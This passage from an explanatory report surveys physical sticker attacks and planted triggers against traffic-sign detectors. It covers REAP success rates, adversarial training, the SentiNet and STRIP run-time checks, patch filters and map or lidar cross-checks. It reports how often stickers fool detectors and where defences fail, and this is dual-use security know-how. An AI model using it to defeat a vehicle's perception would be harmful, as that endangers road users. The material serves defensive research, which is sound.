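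| Detector and sticker | Drawn signs | Real signs | Real signs, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 10 × 10 inches | 73.1 | 39.2 | 5.1 |
| YOLOF, 10 × 10 inches | 88.6 | 38.9 | 12.7 |
| DINO, 10 × 10 inches | 56.9 | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6 | 82.0 | 53.6 |
| YOLOF, two of 10 × 20 inches | 100 | 86.1 | 64.3 |
| DINO, two of 10 × 20 inches | 96.4 | 83.5 | 4.3 |

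The small sticker succeeded roughly half as often in realistic pictures as on drawn signs. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The results on drawn signs also did not predict which types of real sign would be most vulnerable.

In REAP, the large pair of stickers, about the size used in earlier physical experiments, succeeded more than 80% of the time on undefended detectors. Hingun and colleagues conclude that sticker attacks on road signs are less effective than people had believed, but their results support this for the small sticker, not the large pair. REAP is also a digital test on single photographs, so it does not show what happens over a car's whole approach to a sign.

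Adversarial training almost stopped the small sticker but was much less effective against the large pair, except on DINO. In a version of the test with 100 types of sign, the trained DINO detector missed 9.4% of clean signs but, oddly, only 1.8% of those with a small sticker. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to some of the training stickers. It may also have learned that a computed sticker usually means a sign is present, which could make false signs easier to create. The researchers also tried stickers made for each individual sign and stickers computed on other detectors. They found no stronger evidence of a hidden weakness, but still called for more research before anyone relies on the result.

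Adversarial training reportedly lowered average precision on clean pictures by about 5 points, although in the 100-type version the trained detectors did no worse than the originals. *IPG* (2025) warns that adversarial training may protect a network only against the kinds of sticker it saw in training. Adversarial training also gives a customer no protection against a supplier who plants a trigger, since the supplier controls the training.

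The later benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared many defences under the same conditions, but it tested the detection of people rather than signs. Attacks designed to beat a particular defence substantially bypassed many of the defences tested. Defences that use randomness or rely on properties common to most computed patches held up better.

### Checking each picture for a sticker

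Run-time checks look for signs of an attack in each picture the car receives, so they can work without inspection before deployment. SentiNet finds the region that contributed most to the label, cuts it out and pastes it onto other pictures. If most of those pictures then get the same label, the region probably contains a trigger. As a control, SentiNet fills the same region with a meaningless pattern to test whether covering that part of the picture is enough to cause the errors.

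STRIP, despite its name, does not cut a picture into strips. It blends the incoming picture with many others and measures how much the labels vary:

entropy = −sum over labels of p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of blended pictures that receive a given label. If an ordinary sign produces four labels equally often, the entropy is 2. If a trigger produces "speed limit 80" every time, the entropy is 0, and STRIP raises an alarm.

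Both checks work best when a trigger has the same effect on almost any picture. A trigger that works only on stop signs may fail when a check moves it to another picture or blends the stop sign with something else. An ordinary sign that the network recognises very easily can also produce unusually low entropy.

Other defences try to remove the sticker. One early filter smoothed areas with unusually sharp changes in colour, which computed stickers often contain. With this filter, a classifier was about 71% accurate on ImageNet images without stickers, but Levine and Feizi report that an attack designed to get past it reduced accuracy to 14%. *DisPatch* (2025) instead uses an image generator to replace suspicious areas with harmless content. It restored the detection of people better than several earlier methods, but it has no proof of robustness either.

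A warning is easier to guarantee than a correct label. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method, raises an alarm when masks in different places lead to different labels. In Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, it guaranteed either the right label or an alarm for up to 74.3% of pictures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to some pictures that the network mislabels or labels inconsistently under masks.

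An alarm still leaves the car without a reading of the sign, and an attacker can set off alarms on purpose. A check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary signs would also give a driver who passes 50 signs a day a false alarm every other day on average, and the driver may soon ignore the alarms.

### Maps, other sensors and earlier frames

A sticker changes how a sign looks to a camera, but it does not change the map or the shape of the metal plate. If the map gives a limit of 35 and the camera reads 85, the mismatch is a reason to doubt the camera. It is hard to decide which source is right, though, because maps go out of date and roadworks bring temporary limits.

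When a numerical sign and the map disagree, European rules give priority to the sign, and a car that rejected every sign missing from its map would fail their approval tests. A car could instead use the lower limit whenever the two disagree. That would have stopped the Tesla from accelerating towards 85, but a car would still adopt a 5 km/h limit shown on a poster.

The car and the map would often disagree about the speed limit even without an attack. The best car in Thatcham's road tests was wrong at 9.7% of the points where the limit changed. Checking against an accurate map would catch many of those errors, and that may be a better reason to use one than the rare sticker attack.

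Lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can help to recover a sign's shape. Software could then reject a label that contradicts the shape, such as "speed limit 80" for an eight-sided plate. But this check cannot distinguish a 30 sign from an 80 sign, because they have the same shape. A second safety system does not always intervene either, as the Toyota in Sato and colleagues' lane test showed.

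Taking a vote across several frames as the car approaches a sign removes brief errors, so it protects best against triggers that work only from certain distances or angles. It would probably filter out the infrared spot that worked at 6 metres but not at 5 or 7, but the RP2 art stickers would still succeed because they fooled LISA-CNN in 28 of 33 drive-by frames. Spatial memorisation, which keeps a sign in memory once it is detected, makes real signs harder to hide but also preserves false ones.
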